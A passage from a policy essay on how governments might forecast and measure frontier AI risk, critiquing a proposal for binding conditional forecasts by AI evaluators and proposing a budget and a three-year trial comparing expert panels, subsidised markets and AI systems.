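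### Regulation that depends on a forecast

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck 2026) proposes making forecasts legally binding. AI systems controlled by a government agency or its contractor would have read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if current plans went ahead. The regulator would pause development when the combined forecast crossed a threshold, and lift the pause once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down.

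The proposal partly responds to rules that apply only after a model has shown a dangerous ability, which may be too late. It also addresses outside forecasters' biggest handicap, which is that they can't see unreleased models. Abaluck would run the evaluators on closed systems that release only probabilities and sealed explanations, and would not tell the laboratories which models were evaluating them.

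The conditions have to be very specific. In Abaluck's example, the question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without particular biological safeguards. If an evaluator says 15% and the regulator then blocks the release, or OpenAI adds the safeguards, the condition fails and nobody can score the forecast. Only forecasts low enough to let a release go ahead get scored, so an evaluator that always exaggerated the danger would never get a bad score.

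Abaluck would test the evaluators on events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as release dates, benchmark results and small security incidents. That would catch an incompetent forecaster, but it would not show whether the probability of a catastrophe is 3% or 0.3%, and a legal threshold may well fall between figures like those.

Abaluck suggests that the headline figure could be the highest of several risk estimates, but this would add another error because the highest estimate tends to be too high. Suppose there are five risks with a true probability of 5% each, and each estimate is typically off by two points in either direction. The highest of the five estimates will average about 7.3%. With a threshold of 7%, the regulator would impose a pause more than half the time, even though no risk was above 5%. Averaging several evaluators' estimates of each risk before taking the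 highest would help, unless the evaluators shared the same errors.

He would also give the evaluators prices from public markets. If a price counted towards the threshold, companies would have a strong reason to push it down. In a subsidised market with b at 10,000, lowering the price of a disaster from an accurate 12% to 9% would take a trade of about $2,900, on which the buyer would lose only about $50 on average. Other traders could correct the price, but they would expect to make only about $50 from it. A company facing a pause could cheaply repeat the trade every day.

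Abaluck accepts that conditional forecasts don't show which remedy would work. They are better suited to showing that something is wrong. I think a government could adopt the proposed access and evaluators now, and use a high forecast to trigger a human inspection instead of a pause. An unnecessary inspection does far less harm than an unnecessary pause, and inspectors might find out whether the forecast was right. A company would also probably challenge a pause in court, where a regulator would struggle to defend a forecast whose reasoning is under seal.

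### Measurement before forecasts

Governments arguably lack measurements of AI more than they lack forecasts of it. An official who read METR's measurements of AI's software abilities as they came out in spring 2026 would have been better informed than one who waited for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The trend rule that beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also requires only a consistent series of past results.

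Measurement also improves every forecaster's work. If the government tested each new model every quarter on questions it kept private, panels, traders and AI systems could all extend the same trend, and the results would show without dispute which forecasts were right. Forecasts of accidents first need an agreed definition of an AI incident and a duty to report it. Without these, nobody can say how often incidents happen now, so forecasts of how often they will happen in 2030 have no baseline.

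The objection to relying on measurements is that they describe the present, while a rule may take years to write. Abaluck also warns that tests can miss a dangerous ability until after it exists. No test of a model will show whether the EU will enforce its AI Act or whether another country will restrict chip exports. That suggests that, to track capabilities and incidents, governments should spend most of the money on measurement, and that they should rely on forecasts mainly for what other people will decide.

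### An allocation for 100 questions

The allocation below uses the unit costs above, $3,150 per question for a panel and about $2,150 per question for three AI systems with human checks.

| Kind of question | Number | Main forecast | Comparison | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official decisions | 40 | Elite panel | AI systems | $212,000 |
| Company actions | 20 | Elite panel | AI systems and existing market prices | $106,000 |
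| Capability milestones | 25 | AI specialists, starting from the trend | AI systems, and subsidised markets on ten questions | $202,000 |
| Incidents | 15 | Superforecasters and specialists, with twice the time | AI systems | $127,000 |

With $75,000 for writing and settling the questions, the total is about $720,000 a year. That is small compared with the UK's £5 million contract for research and testing, but a government that can't fund both should probably cut the forecasts before the tests.

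Official decisions get the largest share because panels have their best record on them and because measurement can't replace the forecast. For company actions, a government with legal powers may do better to require companies to disclose their launch plans confidentially than to pay anyone to guess them. The panel is then most useful for foreign companies and for dates further ahead than companies plan.

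I'd subsidise markets only on milestones that have published results and that several companies could reach. Employees of one laboratory know about their own unreleased model but not their rivals', so they have less of an advantage than they would on a question about a single company. Hardly anyone trades on these questions now, so the subsidy might produce new forecasts. I wouldn't fund markets on incidents, because a trader could profit by causing one. I'd give incidents extra panel time instead, because officials will learn little from the scores of those forecasts for years and will have to judge them by their reasoning.

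Two conditions matter as much as how the money is divided. Every question should have a named official who asked for it and will receive updates. The Federation of American Scientists' advice to include decision-makers in writing questions implies this. The government should also pay in advance for settling every question, using an account that outlasts the programme. RAND's unfinished questions would be valuable evidence if someone were still recording their outcomes.

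### A trial that would test it

The weakest assumption in this allocation is that a panel's lead in forecasting interest rates carries over to forecasting regulators' decisions. A government could test this by putting 300 questions over three years to an elite panel, a subsidised market and several AI systems. AI regulators make too few decisions to supply all 300, so perhaps 60 could concern AI and the rest could cover scheduled or expected decisions by agencies in other fields, such as drug approvals and merger rulings.

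On the day each market opens, the panel members and the AI systems would submit sealed forecasts, before there is a price to copy. The organisers would compare the accuracy of these forecasts with that of the market's price a week later. Traders would have an extra week of news, so a panel that matched the market would have done well. All three would forecast again 60 and 180 days after opening, when everyone could see the price, and those scores would show how much information the panel and the AI systems add to the price. Because these dates are counted from the opening, the organisers wouldn't need to know in advance when an agency will decide. They should also score two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that follows the agency's past rate of similar decisions.

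The trial could also answer the question about subsidies that Fradkin and colleagues left open. The organisers would set b at 10,000 in a randomly chosen half of the markets and at 1,000 in the rest. The government could then lose at most about $1.14 million on the markets. In a market with the larger b, an official who leaked a decision could help a friend win about $6,900 if the true outcome was priced at 50 cents, and about $23,000 if other traders had pushed its price down to 10 cents. The rules should therefore bar officials from trading in markets about their own agencies or passing on what they know.

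The whole trial, including the panel, the AI systems and the question-writing, would cost at most about $3 million, or $1 million a year. INFER's two-year grant was nearly three times the trial's total cost. Open Philanthropy recommended $532,400 for Metaculus' tournaments comparing people and AI, which didn't require a market.

If results vary as much as they did in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, 300 questions would usually be enough to detect a lead of three points, equivalent to putting 60% instead of 58% on the right answer. The 60 AI questions alone would be enough to detect only a lead of about six and a half points or more, equivalent to 60% against 56%. The comparison of subsidies would also detect only effects of around six points or more. Most long-range AI questions would still be open when the trial ended, which is another reason to pay for settling them at the start.

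The government should announce in advance how it would respond to the results. If the panel beat the AI systems by at least three points, it would be worth its extra $1,000 a question. If it didn't, the agency could use the AI systems for routine questions and keep people for those where a minister wants to debate the forecast with someone. If the heavily subsidised markets scored best on official decisions, the agency should move money to them. The organisers should publish every forecast and score once each question settles, including those that embarrass the agency that paid for them.
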